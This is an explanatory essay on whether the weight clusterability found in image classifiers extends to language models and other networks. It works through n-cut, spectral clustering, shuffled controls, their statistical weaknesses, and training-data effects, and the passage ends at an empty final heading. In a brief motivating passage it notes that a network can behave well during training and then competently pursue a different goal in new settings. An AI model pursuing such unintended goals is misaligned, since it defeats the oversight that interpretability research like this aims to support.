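# Clusterability and modularity of neural networks beyond image classification

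## The open question and three ways to read it

A neural network is a program made of many simple units (neurons) and numbers (weights) that set how strongly one neuron affects another. Each neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a value called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, with an input layer that takes in the data, hidden layers that process it, and an output layer that gives the answer. The weights are set by training rather than by hand, through small adjustments that continue until the answers come out right. The resulting program consists of anywhere from a few thousand to trillions of numbers, with no function names or comments to help a reader.

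An image classifier is a network that names what a picture shows. The simplest design, the multi-layer perceptron, connects every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. In work on clustering, each channel counts as one neuron.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for large-scale structure in the weights of such classifiers. They represented each network as a weight graph, in which the nodes are neurons and the strength of each edge is the size of the weight between two neurons. They then used an algorithm to search for a division of the neurons into groups with strong edges inside each group and weak edges between groups. They used n-cut to measure how well each network divides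 in this way, which they called its clusterability. Any network with uneven weights will divide a little, so they compared each one with shuffled controls, which are copies with the weights in each layer randomly rearranged. Many of the trained classifiers, though not all, divided better than their shuffled controls, so the way training had arranged the weights, and not just their sizes, contributed to the division.

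All of this was image classification, and the paper's conclusion concedes as much, "leaving open the question of clusterability in other domains".

A transformer is the design behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of fragments and alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers have separate units, called attention heads, that move information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately and contain most of what people call a transformer's neurons. Every layer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream, so no direct weights connect the neurons of one feed-forward layer to those of the next. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and feeds its previous activations back into itself, so its connections form loops. A reinforcement-learning policy can have any of the designs above,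 but it chooses actions, such as moves in a game, and learns from reward instead of labelled examples.

### Why anyone wants modules

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, want modules for much the same reason that programmers do. A programmer can work out what one function does and then treat it as a known piece while reading the rest of the program. Filan (2024) makes this comparison in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, the dissertation that includes the clusterability work. He argues that in a system without modules, each component makes sense only in light of a large fraction of the others. Studying a modern network neuron by neuron is also impractical, since it may have trillions of weights and a single neuron may connect to more than 10,000 others. His underlying concern is safety. A network can behave as intended throughout training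 and then competently pursue some other goal in a new setting, and a person who understood its internal computation might be able to predict this.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The first step is difficult because the parts that engineers built in are poor units for this purpose. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers seem too coarse. Groups of neurons are an obvious intermediate candidate. Using the weights to find these groups is particularly attractive because sparse dictionary learning, currently the most popular decomposition method, finds patterns in the activations but leaves the weights that produce them unexplained.

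The kind of clustering that Filan and colleagues used puts each neuron in exactly one group, but a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may belong in several. If most neurons in a language model are like that, dividing them into separate groups could be the wrong goal, however good the algorithm.

The open question is about groups that training produced without anyone designing them. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that all modern neural networks are modular to some extent in a different sense, because they are built from standard blocks.

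### Structure, function and three claims

Much of the confusion comes from the word "modularity". *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) compares modularity to beauty in art, which everyone thinks matters but no one can quite define. It helps to distinguish structural modularity, where a network divides into groups based on its connections alone, from functional modularity, where the groups each do a different part of the work. Filan treats modularity as needing both. Modules need structural separation to exist, and there is little point in studying them one at a time unless their functions are specialised.

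Functional modularity itself covers several properties. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a later version of their study, takes several requirements from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules. One is domain specificity, which means a module should respond to and operate on only certain types of input. Another is separate modifiability, which means damage to one module should leave the others working. Neuroscientists look for domain specificity in recordings of brain activity and for separate modifiability in the effects of injuries, and they have learned not to treat the two as interchangeable.

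So a person who says that modularity "generalises" beyond image classifiers could be making any of three claims.

The wiring claim is that the weight graph of some other kind of network divides into clusters more cleanly than its shuffled controls do. Testing this requires only the weights, not data or a run of the network, so it is easy once someone has decided what the graph should be.

The response claim is that neurons fall into groups by what they respond to, with one group active on Chinese text, for example, and another on computer code. Researchers test this by running the network on many inputs and recording activations, so the result depends on which inputs they choose.

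The removal claim is that taking out one group of neurons harms one ability and spares the rest. Researchers test this by ablation (or lesioning). They set the activations of the chosen neurons to zero, or replace them with other values, and see what the network can no longer do. If removing a group damages every ability, the group is important, but it is not a module for any particular ability.

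Some measures do not match any one of these readings exactly. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters from image classifiers were "important", meaning that removing them reduces performance, and "coherent", meaning that their neurons are associated with the same feature of the input. Coherence is close to the response claim. Importance is only half of the removal claim, since an overall drop in performance does not show that any of the network's abilities were unaffected.

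### One small network, wired three ways

A small imagined network is enough to show that one of the three claims can be true while another is false. The network has two hidden layers of four neurons each, and it both adds small numbers and chooses "is" or "are" to suit the subject of a sentence. Its weight graph contains only the sixteen weights between the hidden layers and leaves out the inputs and outputs, much like the graphs Filan and colleagues drew for convolutional networks.

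The wiring claim can hold while the other two fail. Suppose eight of the network's weights have size 1 and eight have size 0.1, placed so that the network falls into two halves, each with two neurons from each layer, with strong weights inside each half and weak ones between them. Only about 9 per cent of the total weight (0.8 out of 8.8) then crosses between the halves. Of the 12,870 ways to place eight strong weights in sixteen positions, just 18 give two equal halves this well separated, so the network is better separated than nearly all of its shuffled controls. But if each half contributes to both sums and sentences, and the output adds the two contributions, every neuron is active for both tasks and removing either half damages both abilities.

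Now suppose all sixteen weights have the same size and differ only in sign. The weight graph records sizes and ignores signs, so it is perfectly even, and shuffling it changes nothing. But the signs can still make neurons specialize. Say two neurons in the first hidden layer are active for sums and the other two for sentences. Half of the second layer takes positive weights from the sum neurons and negative weights from the sentence neurons, and the other half has the reverse. The neurons in both layers then divide into groups by what they respond to. If the network also has a direct route from input to output that can do both tasks alone, removing the sum neurons does not hurt its performance, even though they track the sums. Béna and Goodman compare this to a speedometer, which shows how fast a car is going but very little about what moves it, an analogy they take from the neuroscientists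 Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson.

In an example where only removal reveals the groups, all sixteen weights are exactly 1 and every neuron in the first hidden layer is active for both jobs. For any given input, the neurons in the second layer therefore all receive the same total and give the same response (one number is enough to carry either a small sum or a choice of verb). Neither the graph nor the responses give any reason to prefer one grouping of these neurons over another. But the part of the output that prints sums reads from only two of them, and the part that chooses verbs reads from the other two. Removing the first pair breaks the arithmetic and leaves the grammar unaffected.

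These examples are contrived, and the last one depends on leaving the output neurons out of the graph. Including them would have shown at least some of the split. The example that relies on signs is harder to dismiss, because Filan and colleagues did take the absolute value of every weight.

Trained networks can also have modular structure without strongly specialised modules. Béna and Goodman built small recurrent networks from two modules with few connections between them and trained them on a task that splits naturally in two. They measured structure with Q, a standard score for how far connections within groups exceed what chance would produce. Its maximum for two equal modules is 0.5, but even networks scoring above 0.4 had only weakly specialised modules. A high structural score alone is therefore not enough to infer function. The result doesn't establish what structure implies about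 function when it emerges from training, because Béna and Goodman imposed it by hand on toy networks.

Researchers have also found a gap in language models between what a neuron responds to and what removing it affects. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) defines a language-specific neuron by the harm that results from intervening on it, not by how active it is. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that when Le and Li intervened on neurons that an earlier method had selected by their activity, the interventions had almost no language-specific effect.

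### Where the evidence lies

The 2021 result concerns the wiring claim, while most of the evidence from language models concerns the other two. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) finds neurons that matter for particular tasks and then ablates them to see which other tasks suffer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses a graph and a clustering algorithm, as the 2021 work did, but its edges join neurons that matter for the same prompts. Because the graph comes from behaviour, a clear division in it would neither support nor weaken the wiring claim.

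Some studies have clustered connection graphs outside image classification. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides the attention heads of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, into five communities with a Q of 0.283. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) also uses Q to define structural modularity, in reinforcement learning. Neither score is a substitute for the 2021 test. The nodes in the GPT-2 graph are attention heads, so the graph leaves out the neurons of the feed-forward layers. The chance level built into Q is also different from a shuffled control. It is an expected weight for each pair of nodes, calculated from how connected each node is, whereas a shuffled control is a whole rearranged network that goes through the same clustering algorithm as the original. An algorithm that searches for the best division will usually find one with a positive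 Q even in a random graph, so whether 0.283 is high or low depends on what shuffled copies of the same graph would score.

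## How clusterability is measured, and what image classifiers showed

Filan and colleagues made several choices when they compared trained networks with shuffled controls, and anyone who tests another kind of network has to make them again.

### From weights to a score

For a multi-layer perceptron, the weight graph has a node for every neuron, including the input pixels and output class scores. The perceptrons in the 2021 paper had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and took in images of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 1,818 nodes. Edges join only neurons in neighbouring layers. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, sometimes removes all of a neuron's connections, and the graph leaves such neurons out. It also leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums of inputs.

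For a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. The graph leaves out the input image and the final fully connected layers. Two channels are linked by a small grid of weights rather than a single weight, so the strength of the edge is the sum of the absolute values in the grid. Many of these networks also use batch normalisation, a step between layers that rescales each channel's signal, so a large weight may have only a small effect. Filan and colleagues corrected for this by applying the same rescaling to the weights.

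The score itself needs two more quantities. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group X, written vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. If W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that run from X to neurons outside it, then for a division into k groups:

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂, rest)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

Dividing n-cut by k gives the probability that a connection leads out of a group, if we pick the group at random and then pick one of the connections attached to its neurons, with stronger connections proportionally more likely. All groups are equally likely to be picked, so a tiny group counts as much as a huge one.

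If every weight in a network had the same size and each of twelve groups took an equal share of every layer, one in twelve connections would stay inside its group, and n-cut would be 11. Before training, small convolutional networks with random weights scored 10.90 to 10.95, perceptrons scored 10.2 to 10.4, and VGG, a deeper convolutional design, scored 8.45 to 8.63. Because n-cut differs between designs even before training, comparing the n-cuts of two different designs gives little information about what training did to either.

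Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so in practice no one can do it exactly for graphs of this size. Filan and colleagues used a standard approximation called spectral clustering and set the number of groups to 12. The algorithm computes the 12 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, I − D⁻¹A, where A is the matrix of edge strengths, D has the degrees on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and when the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. A simpler algorithm called k-means then treats each neuron's 12 numbers as coordinates and sorts the neurons into 12 groups of nearby points.

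K-means starts from random guesses and can produce a poor result. The usual remedy is to run it from ten different starts and keep the best result. Clustering was less stable on the largest networks, so the researchers used 100 starts for those. The final score is the n-cut of the division the algorithm found, and a better division may exist.

The researchers clustered each shuffled control in the same way as the trained network. For perceptrons, they shuffled the weights and then built a new graph, and for convolutional networks they shuffled the edges of the finished graph. Most networks had 50 controls, and the largest had 100. The p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of controls and r is the number that scored as low as the trained network or lower. With 50 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02, so a network reaches p < 0.02 only if it scores lower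 than every control.

### The calculation by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, c and d. The weights between a and c and between b and d are 0.9, and the other two are 0.1. Every neuron then has degree 1. If the groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, each has volume 2 and the edges between them add up to 0.2, so n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. If connections are chosen at random in proportion to their weights, one in ten will cross between the groups.

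Spectral clustering finds this division. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue has the same value for all four neurons, so it can't separate them, but the next eigenvector has the value 1 for a and c and −1 for b and d.

A score of 0.2 means the network is highly clusterable in absolute terms, but shuffling its weights would not give convincing evidence that it is more clusterable than chance. There are only six ways to place two strong weights and two weak ones in four positions, and two of the six (the original and its mirror image) score 0.2. In the other four, both strong weights meet at one neuron. If that neuron is a, then b has only the two weak connections, and the best division puts b in a group by itself, for a score of 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8, or about 1.05. A third of all shuffles therefore score as low as the original, so the p-value would be near one third however many shuffles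 anyone ran.

### What the classifiers scored

The clearest results come from perceptrons trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Filan and colleagues trained 20 of these networks without a penalty on weight size, half of them with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. They measured every network before and after pruning 90 per cent of its weights, and each one scored lower than all 50 of its shuffled controls both times. Perceptrons trained with a penalty on weight size did so in only 7 of 40 measurements.

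The gap between trained and shuffled networks varies a great deal. In a separate run with 10 groups and 320 shuffles, pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 6.688, against 7.421 for their shuffled controls, a difference of more than twenty times the typical spread among the controls. Measured by n-cut/k, 67 per cent of the connection weight leaves its group in the trained networks and 74 per cent in the shuffled ones. With 12 groups and neither dropout nor pruning, the difference on MNIST shrinks to about one percentage point (10.024 against 10.165). Even in the networks trained with dropout and pruning, two-thirds of the weight crosses between groups. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

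Results for 4, 7 and 10 groups were similar to those for 12, but with two groups, none of 40 perceptrons scored lower than all its shuffled controls. The likely reason is that the algorithm split these networks between whole layers. Shuffling weights inside each layer leaves the layer's total weight unchanged, so it can't change the score of such a cut, and trained and shuffled networks would score about the same. If weights had the same average size throughout one of these perceptrons, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would score 0.337, close to the trained networks' averages of 0.31 to 0.33. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of groups that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

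Results were more mixed on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and lorries. The 2020 version used perceptrons on greyscale copies, with four groups and 320 shuffles. Without dropout, only 1 of 10 networks passed after pruning by scoring lower than all its shuffled controls, and 5 of the 10 scored higher than all of theirs. Before pruning, all ten scored higher. With dropout, 9 of 10 passed. The perceptrons classified only about 42 per cent of test images correctly, so these results may not apply to networks that have learned their task well. Oddly, 18 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks passed with two groups, whereas every MNIST and Fashion-MNIST network failed.

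The 2021 paper instead used a version of VGG for CIFAR-10, which classified 86 to 91 per cent of test images correctly. Most of these networks were not relatively clusterable either. After pruning, however, all five networks trained with dropout alone were relatively clusterable (6.341 on average, against 7.977 for the controls), as were four of the five trained with both dropout and a penalty on large weights. Only one of the other 40 measurements showed relative clusterability. Dropout is standard practice, but Filan and colleagues point out that pruning is not.

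Small convolutional networks did no better. Only 13 of 80 measurements on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST passed, ten of them from a single training recipe, and none passed after pruning. The 2021 paper's abstract describes trained networks as "often" clusterable relative to random networks with the same weights. That description is fair for the whole collection, but the perceptrons account for much of it.

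The remaining evidence comes from six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. These networks were much closer to what people used in practice at the time, and Filan and colleagues did not choose how to train them. All six were relatively clusterable. Five scored lower than all 100 of their shuffled controls. Inception-V3 had a p-value of 0.02, which means that one of its controls scored as low or lower.

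| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled controls | Reduction in weight leaving its group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 3.4 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.5 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0.3 |

Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but its shuffled controls score almost as low. Filan and colleagues think the score is low because the network was designed with parallel branches. For the last three networks in the table, nearly all the clusterability did not depend on how the weights were arranged within the layers.

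P-values and Z-scores are a poor guide to the size of these effects. ResNet-34's gap is less than a tenth of ResNet-18's, yet it amounts to dozens of standard deviations, compared with about two for ResNet-18, because the controls for ResNet-34 hardly differ from one another. The results also cover only one copy of each network, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between training runs of the same design.

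### What shuffling leaves out

A network that scores lower than its shuffled controls does so because of how the weights are arranged within its layers. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the arrangement lowers the score, and some possible features have little to do with modules.

One possible explanation for the clusterability is the pattern of zeros that pruning leaves behind. To test this, Filan and colleagues compared their pruned perceptrons with stricter controls, made by shuffling only the non-zero weights so that the zeros stayed in place. They report that the trained networks were more clusterable than these controls "in all cases", but that statement rests on a few representative networks. The fuller tables in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which use four groups, are less favourable. Of 40 pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, 37 were more clusterable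 than all their ordinary shuffles, but only 23 were more clusterable than all their stricter controls. None of the ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout was more clusterable than all its stricter controls, although each was more clusterable than their average.

In the same tables, the average n-cut for Fashion-MNIST networks with dropout is about 1.73 for the trained networks, 1.79 for the controls that keep the zeros in place and 2.02 for the ordinary controls. So the choice of which connections survived pruning accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the trained networks and the ordinary controls. For MNIST networks without dropout, by contrast, keeping the zeros in place made the controls less clusterable on average in nine cases out of ten.

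The p-values in these tables for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST may be based on fewer shuffles than reported. With 320 shuffles, a p-value can be any whole number from 1 to 321 divided by 321, but all those listed match 1/321, 11/321, 21/321 and so on, in steps of ten. The code would produce this pattern if it used 32 different shuffles and counted each one ten times. If so, scoring lower than "all 320" means scoring lower than 32. This would hardly matter for the dropout networks, where the gaps are very wide, but borderline results deserve less trust than their p-values suggest.

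A more serious problem is that shuffling also evens out the neurons' total connection strengths. In a trained network, some neurons may have much stronger connections overall than others in the same layer, but randomly shuffling the weights brings every neuron's total close to the layer's average. A trained network could then differ from its controls just because its neurons' totals were unequal.

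The four-neuron network shows the problem. In the original, every neuron has a total strength of 1. The four arrangements that score 1.05 all change these totals, for example to 1.8 for a and 0.2 for b. Only two arrangements keep every total at 1, and both score 0.2, so the network would have no advantage over a control that preserved the totals.

Unequal strengths can even create clusters in a network that had none. For example, consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, where all eight weights are 0.3. Its best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1.0, which means that half the connection weight leaves its group. The hidden neurons have no biases and use ReLU, which passes on positive totals unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If we multiply the weights into one hidden neuron by three and divide the weights out of it by three, and do the reverse for the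 other, the network still gives the same output for every input. The first hidden neuron now has weights of 0.9 from both inputs and 0.1 to both outputs, while the second has 0.1 from both inputs and 0.9 to both outputs. Grouping the first with the inputs and the second with the outputs gives an n-cut of 0.2.

Shuffling would sometimes reproduce this pattern by chance if each layer had only two neurons, but almost never if each had dozens. The larger network would then score far below its shuffled controls, even though it computes the same thing as a network with perfectly even weights. Ordinary training may not produce such extreme imbalances, but we can't tell from per-layer shuffling. In one set of experiments, Filan and colleagues trained networks specifically to be clusterable, and rescaled the weights around each hidden neuron to a standard size to avoid meaningless clusters. Their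 usual measurement of perceptrons doesn't include this step.

Inequality can also hide structure. MNIST perceptrons trained with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero had an average n-cut of 10.063 after pruning, while their shuffled controls averaged 2.72. The few strong weights left in the trained networks probably met at the same neurons, and shuffling scattered them into small, nearly isolated fragments, which lower the n-cut. This seems more plausible than training having made the networks extraordinarily unmodular.

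Network scientists faced this problem long before anyone applied clustering to classifiers. *The role of adjacency matrix degeneration in maximum entropy weighted network models* (2015) notes that real networks usually have very uneven node strengths, and argues that the choice of null model is crucial for judging whether those strengths alone explain an observed feature, particularly when searching for communities.

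Suitable controls exist, at least for general graphs. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) describes one that preserves each node's number of connections and the full set of weights, and approximately preserves each node's total strength. In networks of 250 nodes or more, the strengths before and after randomisation correlated above 0.95. *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* (2025) describes one that generates the connections and their weights separately, and matches the number of connections and the strengths only on average.

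Both methods would need changes to work on a neural network. The control would have to keep the layers intact and preserve each neuron's incoming and outgoing strengths separately. Preserving only their sum is not enough, because in the rescaled network above, both hidden neurons have a total strength of 2.0 and the imbalance is entirely between their incoming and outgoing strengths. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 paper reports such a control.

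### Fragments and near-zero scores

The other weakness of n-cut is that splitting off small, loosely attached groups can produce a low score. Some perceptrons trained with a penalty on large weights had n-cuts close to zero. Filan and colleagues found that a few small groups of neurons in these networks had become almost disconnected from the rest. If the algorithm separates eleven such fragments and puts everything else in a twelfth group, the n-cut can be close to zero even though the main body of the network is undivided. They judged these scores misleading and retrained the networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

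This is a known weakness of spectral clustering. *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (2018) studies it through conductance, roughly the share of a group's connections that lead out of it. A set of g nodes attached to the rest of a graph by a single edge has a conductance of about 1/(2g), so twenty such nodes score 0.025, low enough to look like an excellent cluster. In one of the paper's experiments, plain spectral clustering found groups using a random part of a graph's edges, and those groups fit the remaining edges less well. Adding a small amount of weight between all pairs of nodes before clustering largely fixed the problem and gave more balanced groups.

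Retraining probably made the 2021 test harder to pass, because it threw out networks with very low n-cut scores, and the paper mentions no similar rule for shuffled controls that fell into fragments. But the researchers decided to retrain after seeing the result, and they don't say how low a score had to be. Retraining a large language model for this reason would also be far too expensive. Someone testing such a model could instead report the group sizes and apply the 2018 correction to both the model and its shuffled controls.

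The image result therefore sets a fairly low standard for other kinds of network. To match the ImageNet classifiers, a language model would have to score lower than 99 of 100 shuffled controls, and a reduction of 0.3 percentage points in the weight leaving its groups could be enough. The seven-point reduction in the pruned MNIST perceptrons trained with dropout would be a more meaningful target, particularly if it remained when the controls preserved each neuron's incoming and outgoing strengths. It is unknown whether the image classifiers would pass that test.

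## Which data and training methods produce clusters

To find out why the image classifiers clustered, Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on data designed for the purpose. Knowing the cause could let researchers predict whether a language model or a game-playing policy should cluster too.

### Random labels

Filan and colleagues tested whether the many small weight adjustments made during training raise clusterability regardless of what the network learns. They trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random noise, each with a random label from 0 to 9. The networks' accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent, which is chance. Before pruning, their n-cuts were no lower than those of untrained networks. After pruning, none of the 20 networks scored lower than all its shuffled controls. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

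The researchers then cut the set to 3,000 images to make the labels easier to memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label and scored lower than all their shuffled controls. With dropout, accuracy on the training images averaged only 21 per cent, and six of ten networks passed.

These perceptrons therefore clustered only when they could learn something. Random labels have no structure to learn, because noise contains no strokes or edges and one label doesn't help predict the next. Yet the reduction in weight leaving the groups was 3.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.5 points for pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout. A network can therefore pass the shuffled-control test without having divided its task into meaningful parts.

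Successful learning doesn't guarantee clusters either. Small convolutional networks classified about 99 per cent of MNIST test images correctly, but mostly clustered no better than their shuffled controls. For other domains, the safest prediction is that a policy trained on random rewards should also cluster no better than its shuffled controls, because it has nothing to learn. With text, a researcher could train one small transformer on real sentences and another to memorise random strings. If both clustered equally well, we could learn little about language from the clusters in the first.

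### Tasks that split into parts

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. In their "halves" experiments, they squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In one version, both digits belonged to the same class, and the network had to identify it. In the other, the digits were random, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so a 7 beside a 5 had the label 2. A network can process the two random digits separately until it adds them, so the researchers expected the adding networks to cluster better.

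The table gives average scores for perceptrons after pruning. The networks in the first three rows had no dropout.

| Task | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled controls | Reduction in weight leaving its group (percentage points) | Networks below all their controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNIST | 8.880 | 9.183 | 2.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Random labels, not learned | 9.336 | 9.326 | −0.1 | 0 of 10 |
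| Random labels, memorised | 8.746 | 9.154 | 3.4 | 10 of 10 |
| Two digits, name the class | 8.923 | 9.036 | 0.9 | 3 of 5 |
| Two digits, add | 8.460 | 9.181 | 6.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Two items of clothing, name the class | 8.447 | 8.800 | 2.9 | 4 of 5 |
| Two items of clothing, add the class numbers | 8.637 | 9.046 | 3.4 | 5 of 5 |
| 512 polynomials | 8.009 | 9.301 | 10.8 | 5 of 5 |

The results for pairs of digits fit the prediction well, but those for pairs of clothes, taken from Fashion-MNIST, barely do. With clothes, the gap is only half a point wider for the adding networks, and their n-cuts are higher than those of the naming networks. Adding is also harder than naming, so the comparison changes the difficulty as well as the number of independent parts. The adding networks got 92 per cent of digit pairs and about 72 per cent of clothes pairs right, while the naming networks got 99 and about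 94 per cent. The n-cut also doesn't measure whether the clusters separate neurons that process the left image from neurons that process the right one, as the hypothesis requires.

Each channel of a convolutional network covers the whole picture, so there is little reason for separate channels to handle the left and right sides. For these networks, Filan and colleagues built "stack" datasets, which put the two images in separate input channels, like the red and green parts of a colour photograph. None of the 20 measurements on naming networks passed, and only 4 of the 20 on adding networks did. All four were made before pruning, on groups of networks with an average gap below 0.4 percentage points.

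If independent subtasks cause clusters, a policy that must steer and aim separately should cluster better than one that only steers. The evidence that they do is fairly good for perceptrons but weak for convolutional networks, and many policies that play games from screen images are convolutional.

One experiment in the 2021 paper used no images. Each network took in two random numbers, x and y, and calculated 512 polynomials at once. The polynomials were all the sums that can be made by including or omitting each of the nine terms in which neither variable has a power above 2 (1, x, y, xy, x², and so on up to x²y²). Each term appears in 256 of the polynomials, so an efficient network would calculate it once and share the result. All ten measurements passed when there was no penalty on weight size, and 18 of 20 passed when there was one, although such penalties usually stopped perceptrons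 trained on images from passing.

This is the paper's best evidence that clusterability is not limited to images, but part of the gap may come from unequal connection strengths, which shuffling evens out. An output that adds nine terms probably needs larger weights than an output with one term, and one of the 512 polynomials is always zero.

A language model also has many outputs that can share intermediate results. It scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and many of those scores depend on the same facts, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. A robot controller's outputs can share results too, if the commands to all its joints depend on its balance and speed. If sharing produced the clusters in the polynomial networks, both kinds of network should clearly pass the test for clusterability.

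The last of these experiments is less encouraging for language models. Filan and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of MNIST and LINES, a set of images of white vertical lines labeled by the number of lines. The n-cuts for the mixtures fell between those for the two datasets alone. They should have been lower than both if networks used different regions for different kinds of input. Without dropout, the average n-cut after pruning was 7.36 for lines, 8.88 for digits, and 7.96 for a mixture in which both contributed to every class. The average was 8.26 when lines had only the labels 0 to 4 and digits only 5 to 9, so that the two tasks did not share outputs. Both mixtures were close to 8.12, the midpoint between lines and digits, so mixing the datasets roughly averaged their n-cuts.

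Filan and colleagues doubt that this result generalises, because LINES is so artificial and the networks trained on it with dropout did badly on new images. They also compared these networks only by n-cut, without shuffled controls. Still, language models are trained on a mixture of languages, computer code and other text, and the experiment provides no evidence that such variety alone will produce clusters in the weights.

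### Why clusters might form

One explanation for clusters is pressure to minimise connections. Filan and colleagues used pruning partly because this pressure "plausibly causes modularity in biological systems", citing a 2013 paper by Clune, Mouret and Lipson on the evolutionary origins of modularity. Ordinary training doesn't apply this pressure, but pruning does, and so does an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the weights and pushes many of them towards zero. If the explanation carries over to artificial networks, both pruning and L1 penalties should make them more clusterable.

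Pruning usually lowers the n-cut. In networks that could not learn their random labels, however, it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled controls just as much, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* concludes that pruning lowered the n-cut of those networks only by making them sparser. Across the perceptrons, small convolutional networks and VGG networks that Filan and colleagues trained on images, none of the 50 measurements with an L1 penalty passed, although 8 of 10 passed on polynomials. An L1 penalty makes a network sparser and therefore easier to divide, but it doesn't reliably group the remaining connections into clusters.

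The L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it mainly shrinks the large ones. Its effects show no obvious pattern. For perceptrons trained on images, only 7 of 20 measurements passed. For small convolutional networks, all ten passed before pruning, and on MNIST the reduction in weight leaving its group was 18 percentage points, the largest for any classifier in the paper that started from ordinary random weights. Pruning reversed the result, leaving the MNIST networks with higher n-cuts than their shuffled controls (10.754 against 9.764). For VGG networks, none of ten passed.

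Dropout has a more consistent effect, at least in perceptrons that learn their task. On MNIST, it tripled the gap after pruning, from 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points. One possible reason is that dropout keeps a network from relying on any single neuron, so several neurons learn the same function. These neurons would connect strongly to the same neighbours and could easily end up in the same cluster. Such a cluster would be a set of duplicates, which is less interesting than a module that does something the rest of the network doesn't.

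These results make it hard to predict how a language model will score. Developers often train large language models with weight decay, which acts much like an L2 penalty, and without dropout or pruning. The closest equivalent among the image classifiers is training with an L2 penalty and no pruning, where 1 of 10 perceptrons and all 10 small convolutional networks passed.

Han and colleagues found that different abilities in language models depend on largely different neurons, and they suggest that these modules form to prevent interference between abilities. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel can require logic to rule out suspects, social reasoning to work out motives, and physical reasoning to judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all three, their signals could get mixed up, and a training adjustment that improved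 the model's logic might damage its social reasoning.

They also argue that language models can form groups without the energy-saving pressure that may have shaped brains, because nothing in the training objective penalises active neurons. However, weight decay still penalises strong connections. They also interpret the results as an effect of interference, but they did not vary interference. A direct test would train one copy of a model on one kind of text and another copy on the same amount of text of many kinds, then check whether the second has more distinct groups. The mixture experiment was a similar test using n-cut and found no such effect, though its networks may have had enough neurons that lines and digits never interfered.

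*Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* (Dorrell et al.) presents a theory that ties modular activity to whether the variables in a task range independently, meaning that the value of one does not limit the possible values of another. In the adding task, any digit can appear beside any other, but in the naming task the first digit determines the second. The theory is about activations, so it does not directly predict n-cut, but it suggests why variety alone might not be enough to produce clusters. In text, whether the subject is plural is nearly independent of the topic, so a model might handle them with separate neurons. A sentence's language and alphabet are closely tied, so there would be less reason to separate them.

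### Training networks to cluster

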